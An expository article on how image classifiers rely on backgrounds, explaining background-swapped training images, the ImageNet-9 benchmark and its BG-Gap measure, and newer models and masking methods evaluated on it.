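# Background-Swapped Training Images and How Far Image Classifiers Rely on Backgrounds

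## Objects, backgrounds and what swapping them does

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "camel" or "fire hydrant". Engineers train it on a large set of photographs that people have already labelled. The network starts by guessing. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly after each batch of photographs, over many thousands of batches, so that its guesses move closer to the labels. Each label applies to the whole photograph and does not mark which pixels show the cow and which show the field around it.

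In background swapping, researchers cut the object out of one photograph, paste it onto the background of another and keep the object's label, so a cow on a beach is still labeled a cow. Some use the resulting images to measure how much a classifier's accuracy depends on the background. Others train classifiers on them to reduce that dependence.

### Why scenes predict labels

Ordinary training only minimises average error on unaltered photographs. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Noise or Signal* (2020) that any pattern linking photographs to labels lowers that error if it also holds in new photographs of the same kind. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. If the cows mostly stand on grass and the camels on sand, the ground alone is enough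 to classify most photographs correctly, so relying on it lowers the average error. The ground also fills much of the picture and has a simple colour and texture, so a network may well learn it before it learns the shape of a muzzle or a hump.

Some of the regularity in photographs comes from the world itself. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* gives the examples of a pot, which appears more often in a kitchen than in a bathroom, and a hydrant, more often on a street than in a living room. Photo collections add regularities of their own. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) note in *ForAug* that objects in ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, tend to sit near the centre, at a size and against a background typical of their class.

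Image classifiers can sometimes identify an object's class from the background alone. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, covered every object in ImageNet photographs with a black rectangle and trained AlexNet, an early deep network, on what remained. It chose the correct class out of 1,000 for 14.4% of the test photographs, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. This design is flawed because the rectangle's size and shape still hint at the missing object. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, instead cut objects out along their outlines and filled the holes with plausible scenery. Six existing models still averaged 13.3% accuracy on these images.

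### Splitting a photograph with a mask

Write x for a photograph, as a grid of pixel values. A mask m is a second grid of the same height and width, with a 1 at every pixel of the foreground (the object that the label names) and a 0 at every other pixel, which makes up the background. Multiplying pixel by pixel splits the photograph into two parts that add up to the original:

x = m·x + (1 − m)·x

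The first term shows the object on black. The second shows the scene with the object's area blacked out. What counts as foreground depends on the label, so in a photograph labelled "dog", the pavement and the owner holding the lead are both background.

Masks come from several sources. Xiao and colleagues use GrabCut, an older algorithm that finds an object's outline inside a rectangle. Nauen and colleagues give the class name to a general-purpose segmentation model, which returns the matching region. Roder and Schweighofer label small patches by hand in a few hundred photographs (287 for one dataset) and train a helper network to mark the rest. All of these methods make mistakes. A mask can be too tight and cut off a cow's legs and ears, or too loose and include some of the grass around her, so that the new image still contains a clue from the old background.

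Now take two photographs, i and j. Photograph i supplies the foreground and the label. Photograph j supplies the donor background, which needs repair first, because removing j's own object left a hole. Infilling, also called inpainting, closes that hole with invented pixels that continue the surroundings. With b_j for the repaired background, the swapped image is

x̃ = m_i·x_i + (1 − m_i)·b_j, with label y_i

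If researchers cut out a camel and leave a black hole, the hole's shape is still a clue to "camel". If they leave the camel in place and paste a cow beside it, the picture has two objects and one label, an ambiguity that Nauen and colleagues criticise in earlier copy-and-paste methods. But infilling can also restore a clue to the label. Xiao and colleagues avoided neural infilling because a network that has seen many flowers with insects on them may fill a hole in a flower with an insect. Instead, they tiled a strip of the surrounding background over the hole, which looks worse but adds nothing new.

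### What random pairing removes

Suppose a collection has 500 images of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand, while 475 camels stand on sand and 25 on grass. If we cut out each animal and paste it onto a background drawn at random from all 1,000 images, the new collection still has 500 of each animal and, on average, 500 grass scenes and 500 sand scenes. But about 250 cows and 250 camels now stand on each surface, so the ground no longer predicts the animal.

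Nauen and colleagues describe the general effect of swapping with three distributions: P(fg), how often each foreground occurs; P(bg), how often each background occurs; and P(fg, bg), how often each combination occurs. Pairing foregrounds and backgrounds at random keeps P(fg) and P(bg) the same but replaces P(fg, bg) with P(fg)·P(bg), which makes foreground and background independent. In practice, swapping preserves P(bg) only approximately. Infilled scenes differ somewhat from the originals, and Nauen and colleagues discard about a tenth of their backgrounds because infilling covers 80% or more of the picture. Using backgrounds from an image generator changes P(bg) more.

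A formal version exists for any misleading cue. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, write y for the label, z for the "nuisance" (here the background) and x for the image. They consider a family of settings in which

p(y, z, x) = p(y)·p(z | y)·p(x | y, z)

and only the middle factor, the link from label to background, changes from one setting to the next. Cows keep looking like cows, but in some places they stand on sand. Replacing p(z | y) with plain p(z) gives the "nuisance-randomised" distribution, under which a cow or a penguin is equally likely to appear on grass or on snow. The formula in *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) is closer still to a physical swap. It keeps the label together with the object's own appearance, written x*, and draws the background separately:

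p(y, x*)·p(z)·p(x | z, x*)

In data of this kind, the background alone gives no information about the label. So if every image feature comes from either the object or the background, the best possible predictor ignores the background features.

Puli and colleagues show that a feature which mixes object and background can still predict the label after backgrounds are randomised. Take the average brightness of a whole photograph, which depends on both the animal's coat and the ground. Even with random pairing, a brighter picture is slightly more likely to show the paler animal, so a network may use brightness as evidence. In a region where the pale animals mostly stand on dark soil, brightness would mislead it. Puli and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, which plain background swapping lacks. Once the model has extracted its features from the image, knowing the true background must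 not improve the prediction.

### An invented example with three rules

In this example, which uses made-up numbers, cows and camels are still equally common, and the background still matches the class in 95% of photographs. The animal itself is now readable in 80% of photographs. In the other 20% it is too distant, blurred or well hidden, and a judgement from the animal alone is right half the time. Readability is assumed to be independent of the background.

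One rule classifies photographs using only the ground, another uses only the animal, and a third uses the animal when it is readable and the ground when it is not. In every 100 photographs, the animal is readable in 80, and the third rule gets all of these right. On ordinary photographs, using the ground gets 95% of the other 20 right, which adds 19 for a total of 99. On randomly swapped photographs, it gets only half of the 20 right, for a total of 90.

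| Rule | Ordinary photographs | Randomly swapped | Background always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Object first, background as fallback | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| Object only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first column shows why ordinary training produces classifiers that rely on backgrounds. A classifier that uses only the ground scores five points higher than one that uses only the animal. Once a network has learned to use the ground, it can gain at most four more points by also learning the animal, so training only weakly favors learning it.

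Training on swapped images alone eliminates the background-only rule, whose accuracy drops to 50%. It also removes any reason to learn the fallback rule. When the animal in a swapped photograph is unreadable, grass appears with "cow" half the time and with "camel" the other half. The classifier therefore can't learn the correct association, and using the background is no more accurate than guessing at random. It ends up, in effect, with the object-only rule, and scores 90% on ordinary photographs, where 99% was possible.

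The fallback rule is the best of the three on ordinary photographs and ties for best on swapped ones, but it is less accurate than the object-only rule once backgrounds are misleading more than half the time. Researchers measure the extreme case with worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the class-and-background combination where it does worst.

Mixing ordinary photographs back into the training set lets the fallback rule outscore the object-only rule again. With half the images swapped and half unaltered, the background matches the class in 72.5% of them. The fallback rule then scores 94.5% on the training mixture, the object-only rule 90% and the background-only rule 72.5%. By this arithmetic, the benefit of using the background depends as much on the share of swapped images as on the swap itself.

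Real networks don't follow any of these rules exactly. They combine evidence from the whole picture, so a strong background can override a clearly visible object. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) make a similar criticism of swapped training, that it leads classifiers to disregard the background altogether, and they build something close to the fallback rule by hand. A detector finds candidate objects, and a classifier labels each cropped object and the full photograph. The system uses the best crop's label if its confidence, weighted by how object-like the region is, exceeds the weighted confidence for the full photograph. Otherwise it uses the full photograph's label. To show why both are needed, they give the examples of a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in view, a spectacled bear with its facial markings partly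 hidden, and a cheetah in South African snow, where the scene suggests a snow leopard.

### Signal, use and need

Much confusion about backgrounds comes from treating three questions as one: whether backgrounds carry signal about the label, whether a particular model uses that signal, and whether the model needs it to get the answer right. In the invented example, the ground matches the class 95% of the time, so the same signal is available to all three rules, but the object-only rule doesn't use it.

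Training a model on backgrounds alone shows how much signal the photographs' backgrounds contain. The 14.4% accuracy that Zhu and colleagues obtained this way measures only that signal. An AlexNet with ordinary training got 3.8% of the same blacked-out test photographs right. Either ordinary training had left most of the signal unused, or the black rectangles, which this network had not seen in training, lowered its accuracy. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

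Researchers can test whether a classifier uses backgrounds by keeping the object the same and changing what surrounds it. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on plain black, plain white and random noise, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs. Some of this drop may come from the cutting and pasting, so a fair test compares pasted images whose backgrounds fit the object with pasted images whose backgrounds don't. ImageNet-9, the nine-class benchmark of Xiao and colleagues, includes both.

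Need is harder to establish, because it depends on whether the model would still have classified each photograph correctly without help from the background. Xiao and colleagues counted the photographs that a model with ordinary training classified correctly as a whole but misclassified once the object was placed on a random background, and arrived at about 35%. That count probably overstates need, because a random background can mislead the model as well as remove the helpful scene, so the 35% includes photographs that the model could have classified correctly on a blank background. If training on swapped images stops a model from relying on backgrounds, the model loses accuracy on ordinary photographs only where it needed the background, not where it used the background without needing it.

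People use context too, so some reliance on it is not a defect in itself. *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language* reports that viewers recognise a car on a road more easily than a car on a lake, and that an object that is unrecognisable in isolation can become obvious in its setting. The effect can be small, however. In *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, Markov and Võ (2025) briefly showed people an object and asked them to reproduce its state, such as how far open a laptop was. People were less accurate with unfitting scenes than with a neutral control, and no more accurate with fitting scenes than with the control. The type of scene explained only about 0.2% of the variation in error.

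People also seem to rely more on the object than a network does. Zhu and colleagues merged ImageNet's classes into 127 broader ones and compared volunteers with AlexNets trained for each task. With only the background visible, the network named the right class 41.7% of the time and the volunteers 18.4%. With only the object visible, the volunteers were right 81.3% of the time and the network 75.3%.

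## How ImageNet-9 separates object from background, and what it measures

Before ImageNet-9, Zhu and colleagues used a cruder method to separate objects from backgrounds in ImageNet. They trained one AlexNet on photographs with the objects blacked out, one on objects alone and one on whole photographs, then tested each network on all three kinds of image. For the object set, they cropped 544,539 training photographs to their bounding boxes, the rectangles annotators had drawn around the labelled objects. For the background set, they dropped photographs whose boxes covered more than half the picture, which left 289,031.

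| AlexNet trained on | Whole photographs | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.2% | 50.7% | 3.8% |
| Objects only | 33.4% | 60.8% | 1.4% |
| Backgrounds only | 4.3% | 1.7% | 14.4% |

Each network does best on the kind of image it was trained on and badly on the others. The object network's accuracy drops from 60.8% on object crops to 33.4% on whole photographs. Zhu and colleagues suspect that it had learned very little about context and the background confused it. But the object also appears larger in a crop than in the whole photograph, so the change of scale could account for some of the loss. The background network reaches only 4.3% on whole photographs, even though they include the scenery it was trained on, because they also contain objects, which its training images did not.

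They also added the two networks' scores together, which raised accuracy on the object crops from 60.8% for the object network alone to 61.8%. The background therefore adds about one percentage point when a network already has a clean view of the object. This is much less than the 14.4% suggests, because the object network can also classify most of the photographs that the background network gets right.

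None of this shows how much an ordinary classifier relies on the background when an image contains both object and background. Xiao and colleagues raise this objection and add that AlexNet was already an old network. In response, they released ImageNet-9 (IN-9) in 2020 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021.

### How Xiao and colleagues built it

IN-9 has nine classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Xiao and colleagues formed them by grouping ImageNet's original classes under common ancestors in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by kind. The groups cover 370 of the 1,000 original classes and are uneven, with 116 classes of dog and 16 of fish, so the researchers discarded images at random until all nine had the same number. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, for a total of 4,050 test images.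 The classes are broad because too few ImageNet photographs have bounding boxes to fill the original classes.

Each photograph had to have exactly one bounding box, and the cropping that comes before classification could not remove more than half of that box. GrabCut, the outline-finding algorithm, also had to run without failing. For the background-only versions, the box could cover at most 90% of the picture, since otherwise the image would be almost entirely a black rectangle. Xiao and colleagues then checked the test images by hand. They removed images where GrabCut had missed the object or kept a good deal of scenery, and background images that still contained an object of the class, such as a second dog that the annotators had not boxed. They did not clean the training images this way.

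From these photographs they made seven altered versions, each of which treats the object and the background differently.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unaltered | unaltered |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle over the box | unaltered |
| Only-BG-T | box filled with strips of background | unaltered |
| No-FG | black silhouette along the GrabCut outline | unaltered |
| Only-FG | cut out along the GrabCut outline | black |
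| Mixed-Same | cut out along the GrabCut outline | from another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | cut out along the GrabCut outline | from an image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | cut out along the GrabCut outline | from the next class in the list |

For Only-BG-T, Xiao and colleagues used the largest horizontal or vertical strip that lay wholly outside the box. They avoided neural infilling because it might restore a clue to the label, and because it can be slow and inaccurate when the hole is large, as it is in many ImageNet photographs. The three Mixed versions take their donor backgrounds from the Only-BG-T set.

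### Why the baseline is itself a pasted image

Comparing accuracy on Original with accuracy on Mixed-Rand overstates background dependence. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that serves as a common reference point, classifies 96.2% of the Original images correctly after ordinary training on ImageNet. On Mixed-Rand it gets 76.3%, a loss of 19.9 points. But its accuracy already falls to 82.3% on Mixed-Same, where the object is pasted onto a background from its own class, so 13.9 of the 19.9 points are lost even when the background matches the object's class.

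Several things could cost the network those 13.9 points. GrabCut leaves rough edges and sometimes cuts off part of the animal, the strips look odd, and a background from the right class can still be a poor fit for the particular object (a shark in a trout stream, say). Mixed-Same has all of these faults, and so does Mixed-Rand. Xiao and colleagues therefore take the difference between those two, which they call the BG-Gap:

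BG-Gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

The BG-Gap for this ResNet-50 is 6.0 points. Both versions also keep any traces of the old background that GrabCut left around the object, so the effects of those traces should largely cancel too.

If the donor's class is drawn evenly from all nine, one Mixed-Rand image in nine still has a background from the object's own class. Let S be accuracy on images with such backgrounds and D accuracy on images with backgrounds from other classes. Mixed-Rand accuracy is then S/9 + 8D/9, and the BG-Gap is 8/9 of S − D. The full drop in accuracy from a background of another class, S − D, is therefore an eighth larger than the BG-Gap, or about 6.8 points for this network.

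The background-only versions still leak information about the object's class, and Xiao and colleagues measured how much. They trained a network on Only-FG, where every background is black, and tested it on the two versions that cover the object with a box. The network had never seen a real background, yet it scored about 23%, where guessing gives 11%. Its only clue was the size and shape of the covered area, which differ from class to class. Filling the box with strips barely hides this clue, since the network scored 22.6% on strips and 23.6% on black rectangles.

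### What the 2020 measurements found

Xiao and colleagues put the accuracy of networks trained on backgrounds alone at roughly 40–50%, though the figures vary with how the object was hidden. A network trained on strip-filled images scored 50.3% on new images of that kind and 49.1% on Original photographs. With black rectangles the two scores were 54.3% and 42.1%. With black silhouettes they were 70.9% and 48.9%, but the 70.9% is clearly inflated because a silhouette shows the object's shape. The Original scores are better evidence of reliance on backgrounds, because those photographs contain no covered area whose size the network could exploit. The 49.1% must therefore come mostly from scenery.

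The BG-Gap depended heavily on what the network had been trained to classify. Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet and found gaps of 6 to 14 points. They trained five more on IN-9L, which contains every ImageNet image of the nine classes, with or without a bounding box, and is about four times the size of IN-9. Those had gaps of 13 to 22 points. ResNet-50 was in both groups. Its accuracy on Original photographs was almost the same after training on ImageNet (96.2%) and on IN-9L (96.3%), but its BG-Gap was 6.0 points after ImageNet and 14.3 after IN-9L. The IN-9L networks also correctly classified 42–46% of strip-filled backgrounds with no object in them, compared with 12–21% for the ImageNet networks.

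Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why the ImageNet network's gap was only 6.0 points. Learning to tell dog breeds apart may force a network to look at the dog, because the breeds appear against similar backgrounds. To test this, they took 16 ImageNet classes from each of the nine groups and trained networks on the same images with increasingly fine labels, from nine broad classes up to all 144. The finest labels gave a gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 points smaller than the coarsest, and somewhat lowered accuracy on Original photographs. They also varied the amount of training data sixteenfold and reported that the gap hardly changed. Their full results are a little less clear-cut, since a ResNet-50 has a gap of 20.2 points when trained on IN-9 and 14.3 when trained on the larger IN-9L. Neither finer labels nor more data brought the gap down to 6.0, and they left the question open. Training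 against small adversarial changes to the pixels didn't help either. Only training on Mixed-Rand brought the gap well below that of the ImageNet network.

Xiao and colleagues count 35% of photographs as needing their background, meaning that the network classified the Original correctly but got the Mixed-Rand copy wrong. In about 3% of photographs the background did harm, because the network was wrong on the Original and right on the Mixed-Rand copy.

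Besides the objection that a random background can mislead as well as withhold help, the 35% figure has two weaknesses. First, the pasting itself can cause errors. The network behind the figure, trained on the 45,405 images of IN-9, got 86.0% of the Originals right but only 73.8% of Mixed-Same. At least 12% of the photographs therefore flipped from right to wrong when the object moved to another background of its own class, so about a third of the 35% may have little to do with a missing scene. Second, the figure comes from a fairly poor network. The two stronger ResNet-50s lose 19.9 and 20.7 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, so at least about 20% of the photographs flip for them, but the true share could be well below 35%.

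Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would fool a ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L. For 87.5% of the foregrounds, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect backgrounds each made it classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects, while most insect backgrounds fooled it only occasionally. For 66.6% of non-insect objects, at least one insect background fooled it.

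The 87.5% counts an object as vulnerable if any single background in the pool fools the classifier. The figure can therefore only rise as the pool grows, and it doesn't measure how often a random pairing would fool the classifier. It does show that a clearly visible object gives little protection against a sufficiently strong background. Such pairings may also fool other networks, and *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) examines ones that do.

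Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on every version of IN-9, including the backgrounds with no object. Among the five ImageNet-trained networks, the least accurate (67.9% on ImageNet) scored 15.7% on strip-filled backgrounds and the most accurate (80.0%) scored 20.6%, so the better networks were also better at using backgrounds. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose much more, from 56.1% to 77.6%, and the BG-Gap narrowed from 13.6 to 7.8 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a network can ignore the background without losing benchmark accuracy.

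The gap does narrow, but it would probably do so anyway as both scores approach 100%. From Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, the weakest network's error rate rises from 30.3% to 43.9% (45% more errors), and the strongest network's rises from 14.6% to 22.4% (53% more). By that measure, a mismatched background harms the strongest network as much as the weakest, though the strongest makes fewer errors on both test sets. ResNet-50 ranks in the middle of the five for ImageNet accuracy but has the smallest gap.

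### Newer networks on the same test

Researchers still use IN-9, and accuracy on it has risen a good deal. The table gives the 2020 figures for ResNet-50 beside those from two recent papers.

| Network | Source | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | Xiao and colleagues | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on IN-9L | Xiao and colleagues | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
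| ResNet-152, trained on ImageNet | Aniraj and colleagues | 97.3 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 4.7 |
| DINOv2, base size | Aniraj and colleagues | 98.1 | 93.1 | 87.1 | 6.0 |
| DINOv2, large size | Aniraj and colleagues | 98.3 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 5.3 |
| iFAM (masks the background) | Aniraj and colleagues | 97.5 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 2.4 |
| InfoNCE, linear classifier on top | Kuhn and colleagues | 95.98 | 89.41 | 77.31 | 12.10 |
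| SigLIP, linear classifier on top | Kuhn and colleagues | 96.44 | 89.41 | 78.35 | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA, linear classifier on top | Kuhn and colleagues | 96.96 | 91.01 | 79.75 | 11.26 |

The middle rows come from *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025), which compares its own design, iFAM, with ordinary networks, networks pre-trained without labels, and networks trained by methods meant to remove misleading cues. With a modern training recipe, even plain ResNet-50 gets 84.6% on Mixed-Rand, up from 76.3% in 2020, while its accuracy on Original photographs has barely changed (96.4% against 96.2%). The newer recipe therefore helps mainly when the object has lost its usual surroundings.

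DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into small square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. It is trained on a large collection of images without labels. Aniraj and colleagues were surprised to find that it had larger gaps than networks trained only on labelled ImageNet, with 6.0 points for the base size compared with about 4.5 for a supervised transformer of that size. They infer that advanced pre-training does not by itself make a network robust to backgrounds. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand, which has random backgrounds, supports this for the base size, where DINOv2 gets 87.1% and the supervised transformer 87.9%. The inference is more doubtful for the large size, where DINOv2 gets 90.2% and the supervised transformer 89.4%. DINOv2 has the larger gap there because it does even better on fitting backgrounds.

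In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) compared three image encoders trained on photographs paired with captions. Two used common methods, CLIP's InfoNCE objective and its variant SigLIP, which pull each photograph towards its own caption and push it away from other captions. The third, LeVLJEPA, doesn't push photographs away from other captions. It learns to predict a numerical summary of the caption from the photograph, and the reverse, while a second term in its objective keeps the summaries spread out. All three encoders are transformers of the same size, trained on the same 92 million or so pairs. Kuhn and colleagues then froze them, trained a linear classifier on each using the Original training images of IN-9, and tested it on the pasted versions.

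LeVLJEPA had the highest accuracy on all three versions, and Kuhn and colleagues describe it as the least sensitive to changes of background. They base this on the drop in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand, which is 17.2 points for LeVLJEPA, 18.1 for SigLIP and 18.7 for InfoNCE. But SigLIP has a slightly smaller BG-Gap, at 11.06 points against LeVLJEPA's 11.26. That difference is too small to rely on, since with 4,050 test images an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. LeVLJEPA's advantage over SigLIP comes from the step from Original to Mixed-Same, where it loses 5.95 points and SigLIP loses 7.03. So it seems to handle the cutting and pasting better, which is useful but isn't the same as relying less on backgrounds. The comparison doesn't include DINOv2 or any network trained on labels.

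LeVLJEPA's gap of 11.3 and iFAM's 2.4 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that LeVLJEPA depends on backgrounds almost five times as much. Aniraj and colleagues tested iFAM networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while Kuhn and colleagues trained LeVLJEPA's linear classifiers on IN-9's nine classes, using photographs in which the background predicts the class. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues found that the same ResNet-50 had a gap of 6.0 when trained on ImageNet and 14.3 when trained on IN-9's classes. This difference in training probably also explains much of the difference between LeVLJEPA and iFAM.

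A network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes doesn't directly predict IN-9's nine categories, so researchers have to convert its output. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) adds up the probabilities that the network gives to all the ImageNet classes within each category. Using only the most likely class could give somewhat different accuracies for the same network. The study applies its method to 24 off-the-shelf ImageNet classifiers and keeps them separate from 48 others fine-tuned directly on IN-9. Those 48 come from six architectures, each trained twice on each of Original, Mixed-Rand, Mixed-Next and Only-FG, to cover a range from heavy to slight dependence on backgrounds.

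### Hiding the background inside the network

Aniraj and colleagues got the smallest gap, 2.4 points, without swapping any backgrounds in training. Their model, iFAM, uses two transformers in sequence. The first processes the whole photograph and predicts which patches belong to the object, and the second classifies the photograph using only those patches.

What distinguishes this from earlier work is where the mask goes. Many networks compute features for the whole picture and then weight them by a map of the important regions. By that point every patch has already exchanged information with its neighbours, so a feature located on the cow may carry a trace of the grass. The maps are usually soft as well, with small non-zero weights everywhere, which lets a little more of the background through. iFAM masks at the start of the second transformer. In a transformer, the share of attention that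 patch i gives to patch j is proportional to

exp(score_ij + M_ij)

where the score measures how relevant the two patches are to each other. Aniraj and colleagues set M_ij to minus infinity if either patch lies outside the mask, and to 0 otherwise. Since exp(−∞) is zero, no information can pass between the object's patches and the rest.

The selecting transformer learns from class labels and some general constraints on what an object part should look like, without hand-drawn outlines. Yes-or-no masks are awkward to train because training makes tiny changes to the network's numbers, and these usually leave the mask unchanged. Aniraj and colleagues use the yes-or-no mask to compute the answer and a soft one to compute the corrections, so the classifier's errors can still be used to train the selecting transformer. They started both transformers from DINOv2.

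Compared with DINOv2 of the same size, iFAM gains 4.0 points on Mixed-Rand, from 87.1% to 91.1%, and 0.4 on Mixed-Same. The gap between the two scores therefore narrows because accuracy on mismatched backgrounds improves, as one would want. iFAM loses 0.6 points on Original photographs, and the researchers estimate that it needs about 30% more computation because it makes two passes.

A gap of 2.4 remains even though the second transformer never receives the masked pixels. The selector processes the whole image and can select the wrong regions. On a separate test with 200 bird species on unfitting backgrounds, Aniraj and colleagues found that it often mistook background objects for parts of the bird. In tests of the design on the same birds, removing the second transformer and masking late, as earlier methods do, lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 76.0%, while making the masks soft lowered it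 only to 85.7%. So most of the benefit on birds came from giving the classifier a separate, early-masked pass. The evidence for their claim that hard masks are necessary is weaker, though soft masks did lower worst-group accuracy by 2.3 points on a test with cats and dogs.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, offer some independent evidence that late masking happens too late to remove the background's influence. They ran a network on two images with the same object and different backgrounds. Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the internal values at the background positions in the first run with those from the second. In the early layers, this was enough to undo the first background's effect on the prediction. Past a certain depth it mostly wasn't, because the background's influence had spread to other positions. On Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto land and water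 scenes, the median depth at which this happened was 61% of the way through ResNet-50 and 57% through a base-size transformer. Wang and Lu looked only at pairs where changing the background had clearly lowered the score of the predicted class, so these depths describe images in which the network was using the background, not images in general.

Wang and Lu also apply the method to IN-9. They pair each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image that has the same object at the same place and size, and take the background positions from the corresponding Only-FG image. This gives a result for each object, which the BG-Gap does not, because it is a difference between two averages. A gap of 5 points could mean that 5% of the objects went from right to wrong, or that 15% did and 10% went from wrong to right. As a check, Wang and Lu repeat the comparison with Only-FG in place of Mixed-Rand, which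 removes the scenery without replacing it.

The ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on IN-9L gets 84.1% on Only-FG, where the background is black, and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, where the background comes from an image of a random class. Black backgrounds reduce accuracy less, even though they are unnatural and were absent from the training images. This suggests that a good part of the BG-Gap comes from backgrounds pulling the network towards a wrong answer, in addition to the loss of a helpful background.

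### What broad classes and rough masks leave out

On IN-9, a network that mistakes a terrier for a spaniel is still scored as correct, because both are dogs. Backgrounds distinguish a fish from a dog quite well but a terrier from a spaniel hardly at all, so a gap measured on nine broad classes can't simply be applied to a task with finer ones. The gap may be too high for dog breeds, and could easily be too low for species that look alike but live in different places.

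IN-9 includes only photographs with a single boxed object, and for the test set, people checked that GrabCut had found that object. These filters favour objects that are distinct and easy to outline. Blurred, distant or half-hidden objects are probably underrepresented, and context should help most with those, so IN-9 may undercount the photographs in which it makes sense to use the background.

Cutting out an object can also damage it, and Mixed-Same corrects for this only if the damage lowers accuracy by the same number of points on matching and mismatched backgrounds. There is reason to doubt that it does. If GrabCut has removed a dog's legs and one ear, the network has less of the dog to go on and may rely more on the lawn behind it, which would make the BG-Gap larger for damaged dogs than for whole ones. This was a modest concern with the 2020 networks, but it matters more now because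 the gaps have become about as small as the accuracy lost to the damage. iFAM loses 4.0 points between Original and Mixed-Same, which is more than its BG-Gap of 2.4, and the base-size DINOv2 loses 5.0, against a BG-Gap of 6.0.

A small BG-Gap can also mean that a network classifies poorly. A network that guesses at random has a gap of zero. Aniraj and colleagues report that some ResNets trained to ignore misleading cues had slightly smaller gaps than ordinary ResNets but did clearly worse on the individual versions of IN-9. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand should therefore always be reported with the gap.

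A network can have a BG-Gap near or below zero and still rely on the background. Xiao and colleagues trained one on Mixed-Next, where the background always comes from the class after the object's own. It scored 48.5% on Mixed-Same and 53.3% on Mixed-Rand, a BG-Gap of −4.8 points. Judged by the gap alone, it would look more robust than anything in the table above. But it scored 78.1% on new Mixed-Next images, about 25 points higher than on Mixed-Rand, so it was relying heavily on the background and had learned to associate each object with the next class's background.

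## Tests on all ImageNet classes and on unedited photographs

IN-9 groups ImageNet into nine broad classes, and its random swap has only one level of mismatch between object and background. Bersch and colleagues built a test that covers 918 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and grades the mismatch from slight to extreme. They pasted up to four objects from each class onto each of 260 backgrounds, which gave 953,862 images, and ran 35 existing networks on them. Average accuracy was 14.5 percentage points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most closely related ones, and every network declined, by about 9 to 19 points.

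The backgrounds are the infilled ImageNet scenes, with no object in view, on which six of the networks averaged 13.3% accuracy. People inspected each scene and kept only those that looked right. About a quarter of the wrong answers on these scenes were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object's class, compared with about 3% expected by chance. A scene therefore often contains hints about the kind of object without identifying its exact class. Losing these hints probably explains part of the 12–16 points that networks lost on plain and noise backgrounds.

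### How to measure the distance

Bersch and colleagues measure distance between classes rather than between individual pictures, and each background keeps the class of the object removed from it. For example, a living room with its television removed counts as "television", so its distance from a pasted hen is the distance between the classes "television" and "hen".

The last layer of an ImageNet classifier holds one list of weights for each class, written u_i for class i. The network multiplies these weights with the features it has extracted from the image to get the score for that class. The distance between classes i and j is

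D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

which is small when the same features count as evidence for both classes. Bersch and colleagues calculate it in ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale and average them. For each background they then rank the classes by distance.

Some decline follows almost directly from this definition. If the features of a pasted image are roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, and the background part points along u_j, then the background adds to the score of the object's class i in proportion to u_i · u_j. A related background therefore raises the score of the correct class more than an unrelated one does. The decline also appears in networks that played no part in defining the distance, which is more informative. The 21 networks from other families lost 13.3 points on average, compared with 15.4 for the eight tested networks that had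 supplied weights. Bersch and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to each of three networks pre-trained without labels, derived distances from them, and found declines of 8 to 12.5 points.

The steady decline disappears under other definitions of relatedness. When classes were ranked by the DINOv2 similarity of their example photographs, accuracy first fell and then recovered, ending about 2 points above its starting level. WordNet distances also gave a U-shaped curve. Accuracy therefore falls steadily only with the distance that classifiers learn in order to tell classes apart. Nobody has yet checked whether that distance matches people's sense of which scenes are odd.

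Bersch and colleagues tried to rule out the pasting itself as the cause. They chose each object's size and position without regard to distance, and none of 18 measured properties of the pasted images varied much with distance. After they adjusted for how easy each cutout is to recognise on any background, and for the difficulty of each background, 9.9 of the 14.5 points remained. In a separate sample of 30,000 images, adjusting for the contrast at the object's edge made almost no difference.

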